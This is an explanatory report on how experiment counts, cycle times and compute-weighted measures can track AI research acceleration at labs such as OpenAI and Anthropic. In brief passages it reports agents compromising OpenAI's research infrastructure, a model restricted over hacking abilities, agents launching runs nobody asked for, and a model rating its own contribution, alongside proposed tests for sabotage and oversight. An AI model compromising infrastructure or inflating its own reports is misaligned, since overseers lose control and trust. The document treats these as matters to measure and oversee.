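# Experiment throughput and idea-to-result time as measures of AI research speed

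## What experiment counts and cycle times are meant to measure

Experiment throughput and cycle time measure how fast an AI research organisation works. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments an organisation completes per unit of time, usually per researcher. Cycle time is the calendar time from the first statement of an idea to a validated result, which is a positive or negative finding that has met a stated standard of evidence.

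Experiment counts and cycle times both bear on AI developers' claim that AI agents speed up the research behind their next generation of models. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and launching training jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a broad impression among the company's staff that such tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Whether this is true also matters to people outside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). To set a pace, the government would need a way to measure how fast the research is moving.

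Acceleration is the rate of progress with AI tools divided by the rate there would have been without them. Nobody can observe the second rate, because a lab that has adopted agents cannot also repeat the same month without them, with the same staff and chips. Any estimate therefore has to be based on the records that labs keep, and a count of experiments is one of the easier ones to collect.

### How an idea becomes part of a model

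A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts text and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Researchers choose nearly everything else, including the model's internal structure, the mix of text and the settings of the training procedure. Most ideas in this field are proposals to change one of those choices.

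Researchers train and evaluate models on clusters of specialised chips called GPUs. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job on a cluster, and an experiment is one or more runs that answer a single question. An experiment often needs more than one run because training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. A single number, the seed, fixes those choices. Researchers repeat a run with other seeds to learn how much of a difference between two models is due to chance.

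*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research and development into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and breaks these down into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. An earlier report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), drew on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers and grouped their work into six similar areas, including the study of other people's work.

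A proposal to add scientific papers to a model's training text illustrates the phases. In the *decide* phase, someone judges whether the question deserves staff time and chips ahead of other questions. In *design*, researchers specify a baseline model trained on the usual text, a second model that differs only in the added papers, and the tests that will compare them. In *build*, they write the code and assemble the dataset. *Run* covers launching and monitoring the jobs and maintaining the hardware. In *analyse*, researchers compare the scores and check whether the gap is larger than a change of random seed would produce. In *communicate*, they share the finding with colleagues, and someone then decides again whether to drop the idea, test it again at larger scale, or adopt it in the next model.

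Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built a small language model named SmolLM3, reports that training on scientific papers does not produce better models in practice and can make small ones worse. The papers' narrow academic style is too far from the varied text that models learn best from. Labs run so many experiments because ideas that sound sensible, like this one, can fail when tested.

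Labs test ideas in training runs that use little compute before trying them in larger ones. Hugging Face's standard trial trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took eight GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. Other trials used the full three-billion-parameter design but stopped at 100 billion tokens, while the final model was trained on 11 trillion. Some trials for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, used a three-billion-parameter model.

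In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can safely rule out a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps one needs a longer test before anyone relies on it at full size. The company considers a change "derisked" once tests show that it improves the capabilities the team cares about, or brings another benefit such as faster operation, without unacceptable losses elsewhere. The change then becomes part of the baseline that the next idea has to beat.

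Developing SmolLM3 took more than 100 of these comparisons. These and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The team still had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of an unforeseen scaling problem.

OpenAI describes a similar process at a much larger scale. Its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process, so agents that halve coding time may not halve the time from idea to model.

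### From inputs to progress

One can set out the path as a chain with four links, each with its own kind of measure.

| Link | What it consists of | How one might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff, computing power, AI agents | Headcount, GPU-hours available, spending on agents |
| Activity | Experiments that people and agents design, run and analyse | Experiment throughput |
| Validated results | Findings that have passed a stated standard of evidence | Number of such findings; cycle time from idea to finding |
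| Algorithmic progress | Methods that give the same performance for less computing power, or better performance for the same | Fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score |

Experiment throughput measures the second link by counting completed experiments, whatever they found. Cycle time starts earlier, before anyone has written code, and runs on to the third link, so it includes waiting, failed attempts and arguments over evidence. Because it measures only duration, a lab that pursued only trivial ideas could have an excellent cycle time.

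OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* report (2026), a sequel to the September one, classifies research experiments differently. It lists them under "Outputs", alongside lines of code changed and an index of the capability of OpenAI's models. Experiments are an output of a researcher's work, but they belong with activity because an experiment may answer a question nobody needed to ask and contribute nothing to a better model.

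The last link has a fairly exact definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes tracking the yearly percentage reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a fixed benchmark score took *C*₁ of computing power last year and *C*₂ this year, the reduction is 1 − *C*₂/*C*₁ and the improvement factor is *C*₁/*C*₂. A lab that needs half as much computing power as it did a year earlier has achieved a 50% reduction, or a twofold improvement.

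### Why measure the middle of the chain

Even if algorithmic progress is what matters, measuring it alone is difficult, partly because the results come late. A new method's full effect appears only after someone has trained large models with it, and Chan and colleagues point out that accurate estimates could require a company to train additional systems that it will never use. They also concede that many of their proposed metrics lag, measuring automation that has already happened.

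The measure is also noisy. When a score takes less computing power to reach, the cause may be a better algorithm, better data, or simply that the lab trained at a larger scale. Some methods also save more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at one scale of training and 26-fold at a scale thirty times larger, so no single figure captures the gain. The measure also doesn't show whether the best results are improving. A score of 50% on some test could take less computing power to reach every year while the best score that anyone achieves stays at 75%.

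The rate of AI progress remains uncertain even after careful outside assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

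Inputs, by contrast, can be measured promptly and precisely, but they show little about what the research achieved. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure shows the agents were busy, but it would have been the same if they had spent the month on dead ends.

Experiment counts fall between measures of resources and measures of research outcomes. A lab can count last week's experiments this week, and the count reflects research that took place, whereas a budget reflects only what was available for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, recommends that the company report evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators of AI progress", meaning figures that move before the outcome does. Experiment throughput is a leading indicator only if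 running more experiments leads to more progress, which counting experiments cannot establish.

OpenAI acknowledges that its own activity data is easy to gather but hard to interpret. Epoch AI calls the broader temptation to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting." Owen had raised the underlying problem two years earlier, writing that it was unclear how automating individual tasks would speed up whole projects, because that depends on shortages of computing power and on whether doing more of the same work keeps helping. He suggested studying productivity at the project level. Cycle time comes closer to this than an experiment count does, because it covers every phase of work on one idea.

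It is notable, then, that the fullest list of candidate measures contains neither. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of research automation and its effects, in four groups:

- Experimental: AI performance on research tasks; the same performance set against that of people and of mixed teams; tests of whether a lab's oversight would catch a system under instructions to sabotage its work; evaluations of misaligned behaviour; and improvements in compute efficiency, the measure described above.
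- Survey-based: staff views on AI use and productivity; and the extent of AI use in high-stakes decisions.
- Operational: how researchers divide their time; how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects, at different levels of human review; and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research.
- Organisational: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance; the distribution of computing power across activities; computing costs as a share of research spending; and lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

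Two of these metrics come close to measuring experiment speed. The time-tracking metric has a category for running and monitoring experiments, and the computing power metric has one for experimentation. With both, an assessor would know how many hours and chips went into experiments, but not how many experiments the lab finished or how long it took to get from an idea to a result. OpenAI has since begun to publish experiment counts, so how to interpret them is now a practical question.

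### An invented lab

The difficulty appears even in a simple example. Suppose a lab has 10 researchers and 1,000 GPUs, which provide 168,000 GPU-hours in a 168-hour week. It runs experiments of two sizes. A small one takes 200 GPU-hours (for instance, eight GPUs for 25 hours), a little less than Hugging Face's standard trial. A large one takes 12,000 GPU-hours, or 100 GPUs for five days.

The researchers then adopt agents that write experiment code and launch runs for them. The weekly log changes as follows.

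| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 90 | 390 |
| Large experiments | 10 | 5 |
| All experiments | 100 | 395 |
| Experiments per researcher | 10 | 39.5 |
| GPU-hours used | 138,000 | 138,000 |

The lab uses the same amount of computing power in both weeks because the 300 extra small experiments take 60,000 GPU-hours, which is what it saves by running five fewer large ones.

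The number of experiments per researcher has almost quadrupled, although the total load on the cluster has not changed. Researchers who need a large run to find out whether a promising small result holds up now compete for half as many of those runs.

The many small experiments may eliminate weak ideas early, so that the five large runs test better candidates than the ten did. Or the agents may be producing many variations on a few questions, because variations now take almost no effort to write, while the good ideas wait for a large run. The log would look the same in either case. It doesn't record what the experiments found or how long any idea had been waiting, so nobody can tell from it whether the lab's research has sped up.

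## Counting experiments per researcher

The invented lab's figure of 39.5 experiments per researcher is a fraction:

experiments per researcher = experiments completed in a period ÷ people counted in that period

Measuring experiments per researcher requires rules for what counts as an experiment and who counts as a researcher. Different rules can change the result from the same week's log by a factor of ten or more, and a lab that changes its rules between two reports can appear to have grown when it hasn't.

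### What counts as one experiment

Counting experiments means counting research questions, however many runs each one takes. The software that assigns a cluster's chips to jobs logs when each run starts and stops, but it usually doesn't record which question the run was meant to answer.

The number of runs and the number of experiments differ most for a sweep, in which a researcher trains the same model many times with different values of a setting. For example, a researcher might try 50 values of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters, to find the best one. The score at one learning rate means little unless it is compared with the scores at the others. The researcher is using all 50 runs to answer one question, so they count as one experiment.

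Choosing to count runs instead of experiments can reverse a trend. A lab that completes 19 single-run experiments and one 50-run sweep in a week has done 20 experiments and 69 runs. If it completes 22 single-run experiments and no sweeps the next week, its experiment count rises by 10% and its run count falls by 68%.

A batch of 50 runs can also contain several questions. If a researcher tries ten mixtures of training text at five learning rates each, every mixture is a separate idea, and the learning rates only give each one a fair trial. Ten experiments seems the right count, though someone who sees the aim as "find the best mixture" could defend counting one. Agents make experiments even harder to separate, because an agent that reads each result before launching the next run may start by tuning the learning rate and be testing a different mixture of text thirty runs later. One workable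 rule is that whoever starts the work, person or agent, writes down the question before the first run and records a new experiment when the question changes.

Counting questions also has a drawback, because repeating tests lowers the score. A lab that makes 100 runs and uses five seeds per test completes 20 experiments. With one seed per test, it could complete 100 experiments on the same chips, but the evidence for each result would be weaker.

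When a long run crashes, often because a chip fails, the team resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The log then shows two runs, but they count as one experiment because they address the same question. Counting both would make a lab with unreliable hardware look more productive than a lab whose runs finish the first time. Some very large runs don't count as experiments even when they succeed. Hugging Face's main run for SmolLM3, for example, built the final model from a design that earlier experiments had settled.

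Evaluation-only jobs, which test a model without training it, may or may not count as experiments. A researcher who tests last month's model on long documents to see whether it loses track of them is running an experiment. But labs also evaluate checkpoints automatically to monitor a training run. A run with 20 checkpoints and ten tests for each produces 200 evaluation jobs, all of which belong to the same experiment as the training run.

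One researcher's invented week shows how far apart the two counts can be.

| Work | Runs | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep over 50 learning rates | 50 | 1 |
| Comparison of two text mixtures, three seeds each | 6 | 1 |
| Restart of one of those six runs after a crash | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic evaluations of checkpoints | 20 | 0 |
| Test of an existing model on long documents | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-up runs that an agent launched unasked | 4 | 0 or 1 |
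| Total | 82 | 3 or 4 |

The last row before the total is the hardest to count. Suppose the researcher asked an agent to compare the two mixtures, and the agent noticed an odd score and launched four more runs. Those runs are part of the comparison if the agent was checking whether it was sound. But if the agent was pursuing a new question, such as whether one mixture makes the model worse at arithmetic, the runs together count as a fourth experiment, even though nobody asked for it.

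Leaving out experiments that agents began would understate what the lab did, but including them makes the number of experiments per researcher rise as agents act more on their own, even when no researchers are working. A lab could avoid this problem by reporting the experiments that people requested separately from those that agents began.

A count of experiments can include runs that have little to do with making models better. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The change affected reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI reports that until August 6, most of the GPU allocation for its reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models,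 then among its newest, went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI calls these runs experiments too.

### Who belongs in the denominator

The denominator could include everyone the company employs, everyone in its research organisation, or only the people who ran an experiment during the period. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 400 in research, 200 of whom run experiments in a given month. If it completes 2,000 experiments that month, it can truthfully report 2, 5 or 10 per person.

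"Researcher" is a loose category. In its September report, OpenAI generally uses the word for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, some of whom may never need to launch a run.

Counting only active people keeps a lab from looking slower when it hires a project manager, but it makes the denominator depend on the same behaviour the ratio is supposed to measure. For example, a research group of ten might be measured over three months. In the first month, four regular experimenters run nine experiments each, four occasional ones run one each, and two people run none.

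| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| People who ran an experiment | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Experiments completed | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Experiments per group member | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Experiments per active person | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In the second month, three of the occasional experimenters hand their work to colleagues who are better at using agents. The group still completes 40 experiments, but the number per active person rises from 5 to 8. In the third month, the last occasional experimenter stops too, and nobody picks up the four small jobs. The regulars complete nine experiments each, as they did in the first month. The group's total falls to 36, while the number per active person rises to 9, the highest of the three months.

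The ratio can also fall while the total rises if agents make experiments easier to run. If the two people who ran nothing in the first month had each run one experiment, the total would have risen from 40 to 42 and the ratio would have fallen from 5 to 4.2.

The length of the counting period also affects the result, because a person counts as active only if they run an experiment within it. Suppose eight people each run one experiment every four weeks, two of them in any given week. Over four weeks, eight active people complete eight experiments, or one each. In a single week, two active people complete two experiments, also one each, so counting weekly gives a rate of four experiments per active person every four weeks, even though the lab's output is the same.

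An average also hides how much researchers differ. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) noted that the gap is more than tenfold. If experiment counts are even roughly as uneven, a few people could determine the average. For example, if nine people run four experiments each and a tenth person runs 64, the mean is 10 but the median is 4.

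### OpenAI's published counts

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments "per active experimenter" had increased through the year and that August's figure was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The report's text doesn't define "experiment" or "active experimenter", or give the size of the increase.

OpenAI divides by the number of active experimenters, so the record could mean that people were running more experiments or that occasional experimenters had dropped out. The second explanation is plausible for August, when many people take holidays. Publishing the total number of experiments alongside the number of active experimenters would show which it was.

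Press coverage dropped the distinction within two days. Fortune wrote that experiments "per researcher" had reached their highest level, which is a different claim because experiments per active person can peak while experiments per staff member are falling, as in the example of the group of ten.

OpenAI said that adoption of Codex, its coding agent, might explain the increase because the two were correlated, but cautioned that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. More computing power can raise the count without help from agents. If a lab doubles its cluster and keeps its experiments the same size, each researcher has enough computing power to run twice as many.

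Codex use and computing power were both growing, so the correlation cannot separate their effects. Comparing early and late adopters of Codex in the same month, on the same cluster, would be more informative. Even then, the people with the most experiments to run may have had the most reason to adopt it early.

August was also unusual because on August 7 OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, among the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models already had about three times the allocation of Astra-class models, and that the total fell by around 2%.

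Researchers had evidently found other uses for the chips. If the experiments they switched to were smaller, the same chips would have run more of them, and August's record would partly reflect a security restriction. OpenAI does not discuss such a link, and a count of experiments alone could not show it.

OpenAI's November report included newer charts of experiment counts. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read them as showing that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out since July, while researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900%.

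The commenter took this as evidence against METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The commenter argued that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large speed-up at one company should be visible at the other.

One person's reading of a chart is weak evidence. If the reading is right, agent use grew about tenfold while the number of experiments per researcher hardly changed, which counts against the expectation that agents will speed up research by multiplying the experiments each person runs.

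It would be much weaker evidence against acceleration in general. If agents had drawn twice as many people into running experiments, the total could have doubled while the ratio stayed flat. Researchers may also have chosen fewer and better experiments, or the cluster may have been full, in which case faster coding could not have added any. (The commenter's "per researcher" may itself be shorthand for "per active experimenter".)

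### Other published figures on research activity

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several other figures that can look like measures of research speed.

| Figure | Company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | OpenAI | 5.7 in October 2026 |
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | OpenAI | Over $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in October |
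| Merged lines of code with the Mythos model | Anthropic | Eightfold increase |
| Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of four agents that run for a combined 25 hours, or about 3.1 agent-workdays, while a researcher works an eight-hour day. The figure is the same whether the agents write five useful experiment implementations or three useful ones and two dead ends.

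The October figure comes from OpenAI's November report, as cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, which helps explain the total hours.

The August figure of 3.1 and the October figure of 5.7 may have different denominators. The August figure is per workday of human labour, while the October figure is a daily average per researcher. Compared directly, they give an increase of 84% in about two months. If the October average covers all seven days of the week and researchers work five, the comparable October figure is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, and the increase is nearer 160%.

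Agent use grew even faster when measured in dollars, with median spending roughly quadrupling between mid-August and October. This is consistent with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Spending can grow faster than running time if agents process more text per hour or use more expensive models. Both figures measure inputs, but they describe different people, because the median reflects the typical researcher while a few heavy users can pull up an average.

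Lines of code are at least something the agents produced. In a July note on a new way of testing AI systems, METR (2026) mentions the eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic but cautions that code output is hard to translate into research productivity. A commenter, Grendel1209, saw a similar trend in OpenAI's chart of lines of code per contributor. The commenter wrote that a naive reading would make research staff eight times as productive, but doubted that the relationship was that simple.

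Lines of code are a doubtful measure of research because a researcher can test an important idea by changing one number in a settings file, whereas a charting tool may take thousands of lines. An agent may also write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. The similarity between the two companies' figures is weak reassurance, since OpenAI counts lines changed and the other company counts lines merged into a shared codebase. "Per contributor" also has the same problem as "per active experimenter" if it leaves out people who contributed no code.

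Anthropic's automation index is a different kind of measure. The company released it in September 2026 along with three measurements of the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI.

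Weighting tasks by their hours is better than simply counting them. If 100 hours of work consist of one 26-hour task and 74 one-hour tasks, and Claude leads only the long one, its weighted share is 26%, although it led one task in 75. But someone has to judge which tasks Claude led, and if a model does this, errors in assessing its own contribution would distort the result.

The index also doesn't measure volume, since Claude could lead 26% of a company's work in a month when the company did less work. A 26% share doesn't imply a large speed-up either. If the tasks Claude led took no human time, and people worked no faster on the remaining 74%, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Supervising Claude would reduce that gain, and any help Claude gave with the other tasks would add to it.

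None of these Anthropic figures is an experiment count, and Google's main published findings on the subject are not counts either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI and credits Google with starting to follow OpenAI's example. Naam compares how long a task the companies' agents can complete in real internal work. Naam's ratios imply that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's agents can complete tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's can complete tasks that would take about 9 minutes.

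Task length describes what agents can do when given work, but it doesn't measure how much research gets done. Experiment counts from all three companies would be a closer measure. To compare them, an outsider would still need to know how each company counts sweeps, restarts and agent-launched runs, and whom it excludes from its number of researchers.

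## Weighting experiments by the computing power they use

A plain count of experiments ignores their size, so two companies could agree on how to treat sweeps, restarts and headcount and still publish misleading counts. A ten-minute test on one GPU uses a sixth of a GPU-hour, while a month-long training run on 1,000 GPUs uses 720,000 GPU-hours, over four million times as much. If each answers one question, each adds one to the count. OpenAI mentioned no adjustment for size when it reported its record for August 2026.

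The obvious remedy is to give larger experiments more weight. How much more weight they should get depends on how much researchers can learn only from large experiments, which is disputed.

### A family of weighted counts

If a lab completes *n* experiments in a period, and they use *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ GPU-hours, its weighted count is

*c*₁ʷ + *c*₂ʷ + … + *c*ₙʷ

The exponent *w*, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much an experiment's size affects its weight. At *w* = 0 every term equals 1, so the sum is the number of experiments. At *w* = 1 the sum is the total number of GPU-hours. At *w* = 0.5 each experiment is weighted by the square root of its GPU-hours, so one that uses four times as many GPU-hours counts twice as much.

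The hypothetical lab went from running 90 small and 10 large experiments a week to running 390 small and 5 large ones. Each small experiment used 200 GPU-hours, and each large one used 12,000, or 60 times as many.

| *w* | Small experiments that equal one large one | Weekly total before agents | Weekly total after agents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 395 | 3.95 times |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 443 | 1,519 | 3.4 times |
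| 0.5 | 7.7 | 2,368 | 6,063 | 2.6 times |
| 0.75 | 21.6 | 16,252 | 26,474 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 60 | 138,000 | 138,000 | None |

With *w* = 1, the total only measures how much computing power the lab used, though this looks like the most rigorous option. If experiments fill the cluster all week, the total is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the week, even if the staff trained the same model over and over.

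For the same reason, the total at *w* = 1 doesn't rise when a lab uses its chips more efficiently. Suppose engineers halve the GPU-hours each test needs. If the lab repeats last week's tests, its total halves. If it fills the freed time with new tests of the same kind, it answers twice as many questions, but its total is the same as before. In that second case, the raw count would double and the count at *w* = 0.5 would rise by 41%.

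Weights below 1 let a researcher raise the score by splitting experiments. Reporting one experiment as *k* equal ones multiplies its contribution by *k*¹⁻ʷ. At *w* = 0.5, dividing one experiment into four doubles its contribution, so the rules about what counts as one experiment still matter.

A weight *w* between 0 and 1 reduces the penalty for repeating tests. If a lab has a fixed number of equal runs, using one seed per test instead of five makes the raw count five times as high. The weighted total is 2.2 times as high at *w* = 0.5 and doesn't change at *w* = 1.

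### Whether small runs predict large ones

The argument for a low *w* rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. The error tends to fall along a smooth curve, so researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests whether small runs predict the results of larger ones for a method that enlarges a model during training. The researchers fitted curves to runs of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They then trained a model with eight times the computing power of the largest fitted run, and its error and benchmark results both fell on the extended curves. When extrapolation works this well, a lab can learn much of what it needs from small runs, and a high *w* undervalues them.

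In the same experiments, the new method's advantage grew with scale. At 10²⁰ operations, the standard method needed 1.6 times as much computing power as the new one to reach the same error. At about 10²¹ it needed 1.8 times as much, and the fitted curves imply 2.7 times at 10²⁵, the scale of a modern model's main training run. A lab that tested the method at one small size would have found a real gain but underestimated how large it would be at larger sizes. The estimate for 10²⁵ is much less certain than the other figures, because it lies 100,000 times beyond the fitted runs and the researchers checked their curves only up to eight times beyond them.

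Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that gains of this kind, which grow with scale, account for most of the progress in training methods between 2012 and 2023. The paper's comparison of transformers and LSTMs, which Chan and colleagues cited, used models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In the revised figures, which are slightly higher, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer at a weak level of performance and 29 times as much at a stronger one.

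They also removed several improvements made to the transformer since 2017, one at a time and then together. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two in computing power. Removing them together barely altered how the model's error fell with scale, so savings like these are about as visible in a small run as in a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to early transformers contributed a 352-fold gain, and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text contributed another 3.7-fold. Together these changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. For small training runs, the researchers estimated that all the innovations they considered gave a gain of less than 100-fold.

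If that is right, a method that greatly improves large models can show little benefit in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods improve large models but make small ones worse. Hugging Face rules out any change that hurts a small model, so it would discard such a method.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Better training data could instead explain much of the measured progress. This explanation fits especially well with the fact that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

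The size of the estimate is fragile. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The share from scale-dependent methods stayed close to 90%.

The research organisation Forethought thinks the paper may have understated that share. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and 20-fold for 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with scale.

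According to Forethought, one test at any size is enough to measure a method's gain if the gain is the same at every scale, but researchers need tests at several sizes if it changes with scale. Forethought adds that large experiments can make good ideas easier to recognise, because a very large gain shows up even when the researcher has implemented the method badly.

Promising results can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training text helps when computing power is scarce, but that not filtering works best when there is enough of it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

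A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team reports that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A lab looking for the next large advance therefore has reason to prefer a high *w*, while one tuning a settled design can learn a lot from small runs. Since most labs do both, no single value of *w* will suit all their experiments.

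### Information gained per GPU-hour

Any choice of *w* assumes that doubling an experiment's size multiplies its value by 2ʷ. A lab could instead try to measure what it learned from each experiment.

Information theory provides a unit, the bit. Someone who thinks a yes-or-no question is equally likely to go either way gains one bit by learning the answer for certain. A test that leaves some doubt provides less. If it leaves the person with probability *p* for the likelier answer, the gain is

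1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose researchers think a new method has a 50% chance of helping at full size. A 12,000 GPU-hour experiment would leave them 99% sure either way. The table shows two possibilities for a 200 GPU-hour experiment.

| | Small results carry over fairly well | Small results barely carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after the small experiment | 80% | 55% |
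| Information from the small experiment | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Information from the large experiment | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Value of the large one relative to the small one | 3.3 times | 127 times |
| Value of *w* that matches | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| Change in the invented lab's weekly total | Rises 3.3-fold | Falls by 25% |

In the first case, the small experiment yields about 18 times as much information per GPU-hour, and the lab was right to run more of them. In the second, the large experiment uses 60 times as much computing power as the small one but is worth more than 60 times as much, so the matching *w* is above 1 and the lab's research has slowed down.

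Measuring information this way is hard. Researchers would have to write down their odds before and after every experiment, and those odds might be inaccurate. A bit of information about a trivial question also counts as much as a bit about an important one. But even rough odds, recorded for a sample of experiments, would give a lab some basis for choosing *w*.

### Size bands and relative size

A lab can avoid choosing a weight by publishing separate counts for small and large experiments. With the boundary at 1,000 GPU-hours, the hypothetical lab would report that the number of small experiments rose sharply while the number of large ones halved, and readers could judge which mattered more. These counts should be easy to produce because cluster logs record the size of each job, though the lab would have to add up all the runs that belong to one experiment.

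Bands don't produce a single trend line, and their boundaries go out of date as clusters grow. A 1,000-GPU-hour experiment may be a major use of this year's cluster but routine on the next one.

Measuring each experiment as a share of the computing power used to train the lab's largest current model deals with that problem. Hugging Face's standard trial took about 300 GPU-hours, roughly 0.1% of the main training run for SmolLM3, so the team had to extrapolate by a factor of about 900. If the next model took ten times as much computing power, the same trial would be 0.01% of the main run and weaker evidence about the final result.

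Measuring experiments by relative size has the opposite problem to using fixed bands, because every experiment appears to shrink when the lab trains a bigger model, even if researchers work as before. A lab could use one reference model throughout each report and state how much computing power that model took to train.

### What counts as a GPU-hour

Replacing GPU-hours with GPU-minutes would multiply every weighted count by 60ʷ without changing the growth rates, but a change of chips can distort them. If a lab moves to chips that are three times as fast and repeats the same experiments, it uses a third of the GPU-hours. Its weighted count falls by 67% at *w* = 1 and by 42% at *w* = 0.5, although it has done the same research in less time.

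The lab can correct for this by choosing a reference chip and multiplying the hours on every other chip by its relative speed. But relative speed depends on the job. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as its H100 but worse memory and slower connections between chips. A job that moves a lot of data will therefore run more slowly on the H800, so timing a standard training job on both chips would give a better conversion than comparing their specifications.

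The alternative is to count arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated to FLOP. The two units are related by

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. For the main stage of training, Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% on an H800, which has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²⁰ operations would then take 80 to 187 GPU-hours. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text.

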